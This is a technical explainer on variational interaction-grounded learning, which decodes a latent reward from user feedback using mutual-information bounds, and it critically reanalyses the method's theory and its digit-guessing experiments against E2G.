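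The calibrated decoder does worse than the plain rule because of its random draw, which is an instance of a general result. Geiger and Amjad (2016), in *Hard Clusters Maximize Mutual Information*, proved that when a variable is compressed into a fixed number of clusters to keep as much information as possible about another variable, at least one best solution is deterministic. Mutual information is convex in the assignment probabilities, so randomising between two assignments cannot beat the better of them. *Quantization of Binary-Input Discrete Memoryless Channels* (2011) gives an example similar to a user who sometimes doesn't react. A channel carries a binary symbol but occasionally erases it, and the receiver must still output 0 or 1. The best rule always maps an erasure to the same value, even though this treats the two symbols unequally, and a random rule is strictly worse.

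Under conditional independence, maximising information about context and action can also maximise information about the reward R, which the learner never observes. When context and action determine the reward, the argument that made I(Y; X,A) equal to I(Y; R) also applies to the decoded reward, so I(X,A; R_ψ) = I(R; R_ψ). This equality is the strongest argument for the method.

*On the Uniqueness of Binary Quantizers for Maximizing Mutual Information* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2020) considers a hidden binary input, a continuous noisy output, and a rule that reduces the output to one bit. The most informative rule applies a single threshold to the ratio of the output's likelihoods under the two inputs. In IGL, this means the decoder should output 1 when the ratio of a reaction's likelihood under success to its likelihood under failure is above the threshold. Xie and colleagues' objective also leads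 to a threshold on this ratio. Their threshold is always 1, where the reaction is equally likely under success and failure, while the information objective's threshold can be different.

Suppose the user can also shrug:

| | Smile | Shrug | Frown |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a right answer | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| After a wrong answer | 5% | 20% | 75% |

A shrug is slightly more common after a right answer, so the best decoder under Xie and colleagues' objective counts it as success, which gives a Δψ of 0.70 instead of 0.65. The best decoder under the information objective counts it as failure, which keeps 0.311 bits instead of 0.304. These bit values are for an assistant that is right a quarter of the time. If the log came from an assistant that was right half the time, the information objective would favour counting the shrug as success, which would keep 0.422 bits instead of 0.371. Unlike the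 decoder with the largest Δψ, the VI-IGL decoder therefore depends on which assistant produced the log. In this example, both decoders still rank policies correctly given enough data, because Δψ is positive for both.

The shrugging user also shows how easily realizability can fail. The three reactions carry 0.396 bits of information about context and action, but a one-bit summary of the reaction can preserve at most 0.311 bits of it. No feedback-only decoder can therefore bring the first term to zero, so the theorem does not apply to these decoders. The simplification still holds, because it requires neither realizability nor conditional independence.

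Conditional independence is necessary for the winning decoder to be a *reward* decoder. Suppose half the questions are in Spanish and the user replies in the language of the question, with the same smile or frown as before. A decoder that outputs 1 for every Spanish reply carries a full bit about the context. The decoder that reads the face still carries 0.412 bits, so the language decoder wins at every β. It is useless for training because the assistant's choice of answer doesn't affect the language of the reply. Kong and Schoenebeck describe the same problem in forecasting whether a start-up will succeed. If both sources of information reveal the sex of the chief executive, they share information besides the outcome, and the designer must either remove it from one source or accept a different hidden label.

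### If the decoder also sees context and action

Hu and colleagues define their objective for decoders that may take all three inputs, so the simplification no longer applies and β starts to matter. A little weight on the second term is useful, as the copied face showed, but too much is harmful because the decoder can now raise that term without learning anything about the reward.

The easiest way to do so is to split the questions into two equal groups by something irrelevant, such as whether the text has an even number of letters. The decoder outputs 1 for every question in one group and 0 for every question in the other, whatever the assistant picks. The context completely determines this label, and the two labels are equally common, so I(X,A; R_ψ) is 1 bit. The true reward reaches only 0.811 bits because three picks in four are wrong. The irrelevant split carries no information about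 the user's face and leaves the first term at 0.412, so its score is 0.412 − β. The true reward scores −0.811β. The split therefore has the lower score, and wins, when 0.189β exceeds 0.412, or β is above about 2.2.

A bandit algorithm trained on such labels learns nothing, even if the labels are reversed, because every action in a given context gets the same decoded reward.

A subtler decoder, which outputs 1 if the assistant picked the right answer or the one listed just after it (wrapping from last to first), does better still. Half of all random picks get a 1, so the label again carries a full bit about context and action. The label is also related to the user's face, so the first term falls to 0.266. The decoder's score of 0.266 − β beats the irrelevant split at every β, and beats the true reward once β exceeds about 1.4. This decoder is arguably more dangerous because it looks partly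 right. A policy can maximise the decoded reward and still be wrong every time, by always choosing the answer after the right one.

| Decoder | Objective | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the face | −0.412β | 0 | −0.41 | −4.12 |
| True reward, or its reverse | −0.811β | 0 | −0.81 | −8.11 |
| Irrelevant split of the questions | 0.412 − β | 0.41 | −0.59 | −9.59 |
| Right answer or the next one | 0.266 − β | 0.27 | −0.73 | −9.73 |

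At β = 1 the true reward scores highest of these candidates, but at β = 10 both bad decoders score higher. The exact crossing points are specific to this example, but whenever success is much rarer or much more common than failure, the true reward has less than one bit of entropy, and a large β favours decoders whose labels are more balanced than the true rewards. This is awkward for IGL, which relies on random actions usually failing.

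Researchers who use mutual information for clustering have met the same problem. *A Tutorial on Discriminative Clustering and Mutual Information* (2025) describes a model that can assign each data point to any cluster, regardless of where the point lies. Maximising the information between points and clusters then divides the data evenly among the clusters, whatever the shape of the data. In the tutorial's example, the points come from three separate Gaussian distributions, and the resulting clusters match none of them. One remedy is to add a constraint that keeps nearby points together.

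For a decoder that takes context and action as input, VI-IGL's second term is this clustering objective, with context–action pairs as the data. Only the first term ties the labels to the user's reactions, and a large β makes the second term outweigh it. A feedback-only decoder avoids the problem because the objective scores its labels against variables that are not among its inputs. An arbitrary split of the reactions therefore doesn't raise the objective unless context and action happen to predict it. Restricting the decoder's input helps identify the reward more than tuning β does, and feedback-only decoders also performed better in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

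### The information bottleneck

Hu and colleagues say their approach is based on the information bottleneck, a principle for deciding which details of a signal to keep. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, start from a weakness in the standard theory of lossy compression. That theory requires a distortion function, which measures how bad each kind of error is, and the choice of function determines in advance which features count. For example, a recording of speech contains far more detail than a transcript, but nobody can write down the correct penalty for losing each acoustic detail.

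Their solution is to name a second variable that defines what is relevant. For speech recognition it might be the transcript, and for speaker identification it would be the speaker's identity. With S for the signal, Z for the relevant variable and T for the compressed version of S, the method minimises

I(T; S) − β × I(T; Z)

The first term makes the summary short, and the second keeps it informative about Z. At β = 0 every signal gets the same summary, and as β grows the summary becomes more detailed.

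In VI-IGL with a feedback-only decoder, the signal is the feedback, the compressed version is the decoded reward, and the relevant variable is the context and action together. The decoder compresses the feedback while keeping its information about the context and action. A thumbs-up and the word "great" should get the same decoded reward if they tend to follow the same kinds of context and action. The decoder can discard hesitations, spelling and lighting if they are unrelated to the context and action.

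Tishby and colleagues show that a distortion measure follows from their objective and does not have to be chosen separately. It is the KL divergence between the distribution of the relevant variable given the original signal and its distribution given the summary. Averaged over all signals, this divergence equals the information about the relevant variable that is lost in compression. For a feedback-only decoder, this lost information is exactly the first term of the VI-IGL objective.

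The two objectives handle compression differently, though. The bottleneck penalises every bit that the summary retains about the signal, while VI-IGL has no such penalty and compresses by restricting the decoded reward to two possible values. *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) bounds the information in a summary by the logarithm of its number of possible values, which is one bit for a binary reward. Geiger and Amjad draw the same contrast between limiting the number of clusters and limiting the information they retain. β therefore sets the level of detail in the bottleneck but has no effect on the best feedback-only decoder, whose level of detail is already fixed at one bit.

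## How is the objective estimated, and why does it become a min-max problem?

When the feedback is a picture, there is no table of probabilities, and building one from counts does not help. Suppose a log holds 60,000 rounds and no picture appears twice. Each feedback picture then occurs with exactly one context, so the estimate from counts is log₂ 60,000, or about 15.9 bits, as if the feedback identified the context perfectly. The estimate would be the same if someone shuffled the feedback pictures at random.

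An estimator therefore needs a way to tell which pictures are alike. Older methods use the distances between data points. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) found these nearest-neighbour methods accurate in low dimensions, but they need too much computation to run on raw images. Hu and colleagues instead use variational bounds, which put a neural network in place of the unknown probabilities. A poor network can only make the estimate too low, so training searches for the network that gives the highest estimate.

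### Predicting one variable from the other

The simplest of these bounds, due to Barber and Agakov, starts from I(U;V) = H(U) − H(U | V). The second entropy requires the true conditional distribution p(u | v). If a model q(u | v) takes its place,

I(U;V) ≥ H(U) + E[log q(U | V)]

and the shortfall is the average KL divergence between p(u | v) and q(u | v), which is never negative. The bound is exact when the model is.

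Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that H(U) is often unknown, and that q has to be a proper probability distribution, which is hard to build when U is an image. Neither difficulty arises when U is a decoded reward, because q is then an ordinary classifier that predicts a 0 or 1 from the context and action, and H(R_ψ) follows from the decoder's average output. In the four-answer example with the rule "smile means 1, frown means 0", a classifier that distinguishes right picks from wrong ones leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. Subtracting this from the H(R_ψ) of 0.881 bits gives the correct mutual information, 0.412 bits. A classifier that ignores the question and always predicts a 1 with probability 0.3 gives an estimate of zero.

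### Comparing real pairs with shuffled pairs

Poole and colleagues derive the other bounds by choosing a particular form for q:

q(u | v) = p(u) × exp(T(u,v)) / Z(v)

Here T is a critic, a network that gives any pair a score, and Z(v) is the average of exp(T(u,v)) over all u, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the Barber–Agakov bound cancels the unknown H(U) and leaves E[T(U,V)] − E[log Z(V)]. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so we can move the logarithm outside and still have a lower bound. This is the Donsker–Varadhan bound:

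I(U;V) ≥ E[T(U,V)] − log E[exp(T(U,V′))]

V′ has the same distribution as V but is independent of U. It is easy to sample by shuffling the log so that each u is paired with a v from another round.

The Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan (NWJ) bound also removes the logarithm, using the fact that log z is never more than z/e. After adding 1 to the critic to tidy the formula, it is

I(U;V) ≥ 1 + E[T(U,V)] − E[exp(T(U,V′))]

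In both bounds the best critic is the logarithm of how much more often a pair occurs in the real data than in the shuffled data. For the four-answer assistant and the decoder that copies the face, the best critic is as follows:

| Pick and decoded reward | Real pairs | Shuffled pairs | Ratio | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 1 | 0.225 | 0.075 | 3.00 | 1.10 |
| Right, 0 | 0.025 | 0.175 | 0.14 | −1.95 |
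| Wrong, 1 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.33 | −1.10 |
| Wrong, 0 | 0.675 | 0.525 | 1.29 | 0.25 |

The average of T over the real pairs is 0.286 nats, which is 0.412 bits. The average of exp(T) over the shuffled pairs is 1, so both bounds give exactly the right answer. They differ when the critic is off by a constant. If every score is 1 too high, the Donsker–Varadhan bound stays at 0.286 because its logarithm term subtracts the extra 1, while the NWJ bound falls to −0.43.

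In return, NWJ is easier to estimate, because a small batch gives unbiased estimates of both its averages. Donsker–Varadhan takes the logarithm of an average, which is biased when computed from a batch, and Poole and colleagues note that the resulting estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information.

The bound Hu and colleagues use, E[T] − E[exp(T)], is the NWJ bound without its constant 1, though they call it the Donsker–Varadhan representation. It gives −1 instead of 0 for two independent variables, and both information terms come out 1 nat too low. Since the objective subtracts β times the second term, its value is off by β − 1, or 9 nats too high at β = 10. The error is the same for every decoder, so it does not change which one is best, but it would mislead anyone who read the training loss as an amount of information.

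### Picking the partner out of a batch

InfoNCE, the fourth bound, uses a whole batch of K pairs at once:

I(U;V) ≥ E[ (1/K) Σᵢ log ( exp(T(uᵢ,vᵢ)) / ((1/K) Σⱼ exp(T(uᵢ,vⱼ))) ) ]

The InfoNCE estimate is high when each real pair scores well above the average of the possible pairs in its batch. Poole and colleagues derive it from the NWJ bound by dividing each exponentiated score by its batch average. This makes the bound's noisy last term constant, so the estimates vary much less. However, they cannot exceed log K, where K is the batch size, because the average includes the real pair itself.

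Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, show that InfoNCE stays below the true value for any finite K, even when log K is large enough. For a binary reward the gap is tiny. Take a decoded reward that is 1 half the time and that context and action fully determine, so that the true value is 1 bit. With the best critic, InfoNCE gives 0.5 bits in a batch of two, 0.988 in a batch of 64 and 0.999 in a batch of 600. (Ryu and colleagues' formula for the most that InfoNCE can reach is too strict here. It allows only 0.415 bits in the batch of two.)

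### Two critics, pulling in different directions

VI-IGL applies the NWJ bound to each of its two terms, with a separate critic for each.

The critic T(x,a,r) estimates I(X,A; R_ψ), the information that the decoded reward carries about context and action, by comparing real decoded rewards with shuffled ones. The estimate is a maximum over T, but the objective subtracts it, so training T to maximise the estimate makes the objective smaller. Training the decoder also makes the objective smaller.

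The critic G(x,a,y,r) estimates I(Y; X,A | R_ψ), the information that the feedback still carries about the context and action once the decoded reward is known. To condition on the decoded reward, we swap feedback only between rounds where that reward is the same. If the decoder copies the face, smiles are swapped only with smiles and frowns with frowns, so the data stay the same and no critic can detect the swap. If the decoder always outputs 1, any face can replace any other. Right answers then get a smile in 30% of the shuffled rounds but in 90% of the real ones, so a good critic can tell them apart and the estimate rises to 0.412 bits.

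This estimate is a maximum over G, and the objective adds it. The decoder has to minimise a quantity that G's training maximises, so the two oppose each other. Writing Y′ for feedback swapped within a decoded value, and R′ for a shuffled decoded reward, the whole problem is

min over ψ, max over G, min over T of
E[G(X,A,Y,R_ψ)] − E[exp(G(X,A,Y′,R_ψ))] − β × (E[T(X,A,R_ψ)] − E[exp(T(X,A,R′))])

Hu and colleagues describe this as three nested levels. But G and T appear in separate parts of the formula, so their order does not matter, and it is simpler to think of a decoder and T on one side and G on the other. Their Theorem 4.1 states that this problem is equivalent to the original objective, provided that the two families of critics contain the best critic for every decoder.

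### What a weak critic does

If T is weak, it underestimates the decoder's information. Sampling error aside, this is safe because a decoder that scores 0.4 bits carries at least 0.4 bits. A weak G is dangerous because it underestimates the quantity being minimised, so training can lower the objective by moving the decoder to wherever G fails to detect a dependence. Poole and colleagues note more generally that minimising dependence calls for an upper bound, although many methods minimise a lower one.

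Suppose G receives the position of the pick and the user's face but cannot read the question. Position alone carries no information about the face, so G's estimate is zero for every feedback-only decoder. At β = 0, a constant decoder therefore ties with the correct one. At any positive β, T separates them, because a constant carries no information. This is one way β can matter in practice for feedback-only decoders, even though it does not affect which of them is best when the terms are exact.

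G must combine its inputs as well as receive them. In the digit game, it has to recognise the digit in the context picture and compare it with the guess, which is most of the task that the policy will later have to learn. A critic that scores the context, the action, the feedback and the decoded reward separately and adds up the scores can never produce a positive estimate of the information, because shuffling does not change the average of any separate score. Hu and colleagues describe their critics as small networks that process each image, followed by one linear layer over the combined results. Taken literally, this describes an additive critic, but their method did learn, so the code presumably mixes the inputs in some further way.

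The opposition between ψ and G is not inherent in the objective. It comes from the choice of bound. Hu and colleagues do not consider the following alternative, but the chain rule gives

I(Y; X,A | R_ψ) = I(X,A; Y) + H(R_ψ | X,A) + H(R_ψ | Y) − H(R_ψ) − H(R_ψ | X,A,Y)

The data fix I(X,A; Y), and all the other terms are entropies of a 0-or-1 label. H(R_ψ) follows from the decoder's average output, and H(R_ψ | X,A,Y) is the average uncertainty in its individual outputs. The remaining two are the label's uncertainty given the context and action, and its uncertainty given the feedback. The log loss of a trained classifier is an upper bound on each. With these losses in place of the two entropies, every network would minimise the same objective, and a poor classifier could make a decoder look worse than it is, but not better.

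The estimate is simpler still with a feedback-only decoder, because H(R_ψ | Y) equals H(R_ψ | X,A,Y) and the two terms cancel. A single classifier that predicts the decoded reward from context and action is then enough. Only experiments can show whether this version would train better than the two critics.

### The algorithm step by step

VI-IGL learns from a fixed log of contexts, actions and feedback that some earlier policy collected. Training goes as follows:

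1. Take a batch of rounds, 600 in the experiments. For each round, draw several decoded rewards from the decoder's output. Hu and colleagues draw five, so an output of 0.8 gives four 1s and one 0 on average.
2. Make the shuffled samples. For T, give each context and action a decoded reward from elsewhere in the batch. For G, keep the context, action and decoded reward, and replace the feedback with feedback from a copy that has the same decoded reward.
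3. Compute both information estimates from the real and shuffled samples.
4. Change the critics' parameters by a small gradient step that raises their estimates, and the decoder's by a step that lowers the objective.
5. After training, choose between ψ and 1 − ψ.
6. Train a policy on the decoded rewards with a standard contextual bandit algorithm.

Drawing several times in step 1 gives step 2 more samples to use. Computing the distribution of feedback given a decoded reward of 1 is intractable for images, but sampling from it only requires picking among the copies whose draw was 1. A drawn 0 or 1 does not change smoothly with the decoder's parameters, which complicates the decoder's gradient step. Hu and colleagues' theoretical analysis avoids the draws by counting each round under both labels, weighted by the decoder's probabilities.

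In their experiments, Hu and colleagues trained for 1,000 epochs, alternating between the critics and the decoder so that each got half. Their pseudocode uses one batch per epoch, which would make 1,000 epochs equal to ten passes through a log of 60,000 rounds. They limited the size of each gradient step and used a moving average to keep training stable.

The objective has the same value for ψ and 1 − ψ, so in step 5 Hu and colleagues keep whichever gives the logged policy a decoded return below 0.5. This works in the four-answer example, where the correct decoder gives 0.3 and its reverse gives 0.7. But it can fail with a polite user, such as one who smiles after 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Random picks are wrong three times in four but still get a smile 69% of the time, so the rule keeps the decoder that treats smiles as failure, and the policy learns to make the user frown.

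Xie and colleagues' objective would choose the correct decoder for this user, because it favours the decoder whose return a policy can raise furthest above that of random picks. The possible gain is 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.26 for the correct decoder and 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.09 for the reversed one. Someone using VI-IGL could make the same comparison in step 5 by training a policy for each decoder.

### Replacing the KL divergence

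Mutual information is a KL divergence between real and shuffled data, and other divergences can do the same job. An f-divergence has the form

D_f(P‖Q) = E_Q[f(P/Q)]

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The choice f(u) = u log u gives the KL divergence, and f(u) = (u − 1)² gives Pearson's χ² divergence. Hu and colleagues' extended method, f-VI-IGL, allows a different f for each term. The bound has the same structure as before:

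D_f(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[T] − E_Q[f*(T)], with f*(t) the largest value of ut − f(u) over u

For the KL divergence, f*(t) = exp(t − 1), which gives the NWJ bound, including its constant. For χ², f*(t) = t + t²/4 when t ≥ −2. A square grows much more slowly than an exponential, so a few extreme scores have less influence on the average with χ².

The χ² divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence in nats. In the example, the constant decoder leaves 0.286 nats of dependence measured by KL and 0.571 measured by χ². One combination Hu and colleagues tried uses χ² for the minimised term and KL for the other, which makes the objective an upper bound on the original. But G still estimates the χ² term from below, so a weak G can miss dependence here too. The chain rule also fails for χ² in general, so the argument that β is irrelevant for feedback-only decoders no longer applies.

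### What the sample-complexity theorem promises

Hu and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 concerns how close the learned decoder's objective comes to the best possible value, given a log of K rounds. It covers feedback-only decoders whose outputs stay between c and 1 − c, and critics whose scores stay between −B and B. With high probability the difference is at most on the order of

max(1, β) × ((1 − c)/c)² × √(C/K)

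leaving out a logarithmic factor. Four times as much data halves the error, which is the usual rate.

The other factors can make the bound very large. C depends on how many groups the reactions fall into, where two reactions share a group if every decoder and critic treats them almost identically. It grows with the cube of this number, with exp(2B), and with the rarity of each group. With only ten equally common groups, B = 2 and K = 60,000, √(C/K) is about 10, while a decoded reward carries at most 0.69 nats. Images fall into far more than ten groups. The factor in c increases the bound further. It is 361 when c is 0.05, and it grows without limit as c approaches zero, which would allow the firm 0-or-1 decoders that carry the most information. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be prohibitively large for deep networks and suggest that gradient-based training explains why the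 method works anyway.

Even a tight bound of this kind assumes an algorithm that finds the exact minimum on the logged data, which alternating gradient steps may not do. It also covers only the value of the objective, not the return of the final policy. A decoder and its reverse have the same objective value, so the theorem cannot be used to distinguish a policy that pleases the user from one that displeases them.

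### Which limits matter for a binary reward

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a limit on any method that computes a lower bound from N samples and is right 99% of the time, whatever the data. The bound will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats, however large the true mutual information is. The reason is easiest to see in the exponential average. An event with probability 1/N has at least a one-in-four chance of not appearing in N samples, but it can dominate the average if its score is high enough, so a trustworthy bound has to allow for such events. The paper also identifies an error in the proof that MINE, a popular estimator based on Donsker–Varadhan, needs only a moderate number of samples.

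*Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) shows that even with the best possible critic, the NWJ estimate has a variance of at least (exp(I) − 1)/n, where I is the true mutual information in nats and n is the number of shuffled samples. At 10 nats and 600 samples, the standard deviation is at least about 6 nats.

These problems mostly disappear for I(X,A; R_ψ), because a binary label cannot carry more than log 2, or 0.69 nats. *Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* (2021), which uses the same bounds to plan experiments, concludes that avoiding exponential growth in the number of samples needed requires additional assumptions about the data. Restricting the label to two values is a strong assumption of this kind. It keeps the variance of the exponential average at or below 1/n when the critic is optimal, since no pair can be more than 1/P(r)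 times as common in the real data as in the shuffled data. With 600 samples, the standard deviation is at most 0.041 nats, or 0.06 bits. That is small compared with the 0.412 bits that the face carries, but not compared with the 0.007 bits that separated the two ways of decoding a shrug, so choosing between such similar decoders requires averaging over many batches.

In experiments, these estimators have worked better when the mutual information is low. In Foresti and colleagues' benchmark, variational estimators stayed accurate with as few as 500 samples when the information was low, but failed when it was high. They also handled high-dimensional inputs well, because a critic need not model details that the two variables do not share. Poole and colleagues compared the gradients of several bounds with the true gradient and found that InfoNCE-like bounds did best for small batches and low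 information. This suggests replacing NWJ with InfoNCE when training T. InfoNCE would also take little compute here, since with only two possible labels the critic needs just two scores for each context and action.

A low ceiling does not prevent overfitting, because a flexible critic can memorise which samples are real, and the estimate then includes dependence that does not exist. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) proposes using a test set to decide when to stop training, before overfitting causes runaway growth in estimates from the Donsker–Varadhan family. Its method worked on 784-dimensional images, the size of the digit pictures, with about 10,000 samples, but it is reliable only if a few underlying variables account for the dependence. A latent reward would be an ideal case if it explained all of the feedback's dependence on context and action.

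The first term, I(Y; X,A | R_ψ), has no such ceiling in general. If conditional independence holds and the decoder sees only feedback, this term is also at most log 2, because everything the feedback reveals about context and action comes through a binary reward. But if users quote the question in their replies, the feedback could carry dozens of bits about the context, and a binary decoded reward can remove at most one of them. Measuring that reduction means detecting a difference of at most one bit between two large, very noisy estimates. G is therefore least reliable when the feedback violates conditional independence, the assumption this term is supposed to enforce.

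Song and Ermon's tests on images show what to expect in that case. One test estimates the mutual information between an image and its visible part, then repeats this for two independent images and their visible parts, which should double the result. The estimates from critic-based methods barely rose unless the visible parts were very small. They conclude that successfully optimising these estimates may have little to do with optimising mutual information. *MIST* (2025), an estimator trained on many datasets with known mutual information, also fails the doubling test, and the paper calls the reliability of such estimators during optimisation an open challenge.

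An accurate estimate of mutual information may matter less when the estimate is used to train something else. Ryu and colleagues made InfoNCE's estimates much more accurate by adding the option that none of the candidates is the real partner, but the image representations learned with this version were no better for later tasks. Training a decoder likewise requires only that candidate decoders be ranked correctly. A constant error, like the missing 1 in Hu and colleagues' formula, doesn't change the ranking, but an error that varies between decoders can, and a weak G produces such errors. Dropping G avoids these errors when the decoders are feedback-only, because the second term alone then ranks them correctly.

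## How well did the method work in its experiments?

VI-IGL did about as well as E2G, the algorithm of Xie and colleagues, when feedback was clean, and 26 to 57 percentage points better when it was noisy. Hu and colleagues obtained both results on versions of the digit-guessing game, and accuracy varied widely from run to run. Their other tests suggest that much of the advantage comes from how VI-IGL trains rather than from which decoder scores highest on its objective.

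### Four kinds of noise

In the easy version of the game, a right guess produces a picture of a 1 and a wrong guess produces a picture of a 0. To imitate noisy sources such as brain recordings, Hu and colleagues replaced this picture with a different one in 10%, 20% or 30% of rounds. They tried four replacement rules. The table shows what each rule produces when the true digit is 5 and the learner guesses 5 (right) or 6 (wrong). Only the last digit of each sum counts.

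| Noise | Replacement picture | Guess 5 | Guess 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | The letter t if right, f if wrong | t | f |
| Action-dependent | The guess, plus 3 if right or minus 3 if wrong | 8 | 3 |
| Context-dependent | The true digit, plus 3 if right or minus 3 if wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Both | The guess plus the true digit, plus 3 if right or minus 3 if wrong | 3 | 8 |

With independent noise, a decoder that learns all four symbols can still recover the reward perfectly, because a t only follows a right guess and an f only follows a wrong one. Conditional independence also holds, but the other three rules break it because the replacement picture depends on the guess, the true digit or both.

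For each condition, Hu and colleagues trained on a log of 60,000 random guesses, fitted a linear policy to the decoded rewards, and tested the policy on 10,000 new pictures. They repeated this 16 times.

### The comparison with E2G

The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs. The standard error of an average over 16 runs is a quarter of the standard deviation.

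| Noise | Level | VI-IGL, β = 0 | VI-IGL, β = 10 | E2G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.7 ± 27.3 | 81.6 ± 7.9 | 82.2 ± 4.3 |
| Independent | 10% | 60.6 ± 15.5 | 71.0 ± 16.2 | 25.0 ± 18.4 |
| Action | 10% | 64.8 ± 17.9 | 73.6 ± 16.0 | 21.6 ± 12.4 |
| Context | 10% | 52.4 ± 25.3 | 72.1 ± 10.2 | 15.4 ± 14.3 |
| Both | 10% | 63.4 ± 16.4 | 65.2 ± 16.3 | 20.6 ± 14.8 |
| Independent | 20% | 54.6 ± 23.5 | 68.8 ± 16.2 | 18.5 ± 13.1 |
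| Action | 20% | 43.9 ± 23.5 | 64.1 ± 18.7 | 15.1 ± 11.7 |
| Context | 20% | 49.0 ± 25.9 | 62.7 ± 21.6 | 21.0 ± 13.3 |
| Both | 20% | 57.6 ± 24.3 | 62.8 ± 23.9 | 17.2 ± 13.7 |
| Independent | 30% | 56.9 ± 21.4 | 57.8 ± 19.0 | 16.8 ± 12.7 |
| Action | 30% | 33.6 ± 22.3 | 42.8 ± 17.2 | 16.4 ± 12.6 |
| Context | 30% | 50.5 ± 21.2 | 51.4 ± 18.3 | 24.6 ± 16.4 |
| Both | 30% | 50.6 ± 22.6 | 50.3 ± 18.1 | 18.5 ± 14.7 |

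In every noisy condition, VI-IGL at β = 10 beats E2G by more than four standard errors, a gap too large to be due to chance. VI-IGL beats E2G in these conditions even at β = 0.

The reason E2G does so badly is less clear. Hu and colleagues argue that noise makes the feedback after right and wrong guesses too similar for any decoder to tell apart, which violates Xie and colleagues' identifiability assumption. For example, under context-dependent noise, a wrong guess can produce a picture of a 1 when the true digit is 4.

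This can happen, but it is rare. If all ten digits are equally common, context-dependent noise at the 10% level produces a 1 after 1% of wrong guesses and 91% of right ones. A decoder that outputs 1 only for a picture of a 1 then has a Δψ of 0.90, which falls to 0.70 at the 30% level. The correct solution therefore scores about 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63 on E2G's objective at the highest noise level. A swapped solution can gain at most 0.07 from the unreplaced pictures and 0.30 from the replaced ones, so its score cannot exceed 0.37. The argument fails completely under independent noise, where E2G's accuracy falls to 25% even though a perfect decoder still exists.

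E2G's objective therefore still favours the right answer in all of these games, so the failure must come from the training. The results across noise levels also suggest this. Accuracy collapses at 10% noise and then barely changes, and under context-dependent noise it rises slightly as the noise increases. If the problem were that the feedback was too hard to tell apart, accuracy should keep falling.

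The noiseless result for the baseline, E2G, has the same average and standard deviation as the one Xie and colleagues published. An exact match would be surprising, because Xie and colleagues used linear models, whereas Hu and colleagues say they ran E2G with the same two-layer networks as VI-IGL. Hu and colleagues may have copied the noiseless figure from the earlier paper. If so, the table doesn't show that the implementation that failed at 10% noise would have reached 82% without noise.

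### Why β matters in practice

Raising β from 0 to 10 improves noiseless accuracy by 26 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that the second information term is necessary and attribute its benefit to robustness to noise in the feedback.

However, the results in this table come from decoders that see only the feedback. When the information terms are exact, β cannot change which of these decoders is best. The benefit is also largest when there is no noise, which is unexpected for a defence against noise. Averaged over the four kinds of noise, β = 10 adds 10 points at the 10% level, 13 at 20% and only 3 at 30%.

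A more likely explanation is that the critic G is weak. At β = 0, the decoder learns only from G, so nothing corrects G's mistakes. At β = 10, the two terms ideally push a feedback-only decoder in the same direction, and ten elevenths of that push comes from T, the safer critic. Hu and colleagues also cap the size of each gradient step, so a large β mainly changes each critic's share of the step rather than the step's size.

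The spread between runs fits this explanation. Eight runs at 83% and eight at 28% would give roughly the noiseless average of 55.7% and standard deviation of 27.3. The actual runs were probably less evenly split, but with β = 0 some must have gone well and others badly, as one would expect if training sometimes stalls at a poor decoder. Hu and colleagues suspect that the variance comes from training several networks jointly and from the networks' starting values.

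The weak-critic explanation is incomplete. Hu and colleagues also tried β at 5, 15 and 20. Without noise, accuracy rises from 55.7% at β = 0 to 69.7% at 5 and 81.6% at 10, then falls to 79.1% at 15 and 72.7% at 20. With 10% noise, accuracy is also lower at β = 20 than at β = 10 for all four kinds. Raising β from 10 to 20 hardly changes the balance between the critics, so something else must cause the decline. It would be useful to train with T alone, which has the same ideal solution for these decoders, because if accuracy stayed high, G would be the problem.

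In the sweep at 10% noise, the best of the five values is 15 for independent noise, 10 for noise that depends on only the action or only the context, and 5 for noise that depends on both. Finding these values and weeding out bad runs both require measuring accuracy against the true labels, which an IGL learner does not have. Accuracy varies widely between runs, so someone who trains a decoder once for a real user could get a result far from the average. It would help to know whether the final value of the objective predicts accuracy, because if it does, the learner could restart training until that value was good.

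### Other divergences and richer decoders

Hu and colleagues tried two more variations, both at β = 10. The first replaces the KL divergence with Pearson's χ² divergence, in both information terms or in only one. The second lets the decoder see the context and the action as well as the feedback. The noise level is 10% throughout.

| Noise | Feedback only, KL | Feedback only, χ² | Feedback only, mixed | Context, action and feedback, KL |
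|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 ± 7.9 | 74.8 ± 13.3 | 77.3 ± 11.1 | 62.5 ± 19.1 |
| Independent | 71.0 ± 16.2 | 72.7 ± 17.4 | 74.1 ± 12.7 | 42.0 ± 24.1 |
| Action | 73.6 ± 16.0 | 65.3 ± 11.1 | 71.5 ± 16.7 | 49.6 ± 24.4 |
| Context | 72.1 ± 10.2 | 76.2 ± 11.5 | 69.4 ± 11.5 | 46.2 ± 16.9 |
| Both | 65.2 ± 16.3 | 70.4 ± 15.5 | 64.6 ± 14.7 | 59.4 ± 17.4 |

The data are too noisy to support Hu and colleagues' conclusion that different divergences suit different kinds of noise. No difference between two divergences in the same row reaches twice its standard error, so the divergence that appears best in each row could easily change with another 16 runs.

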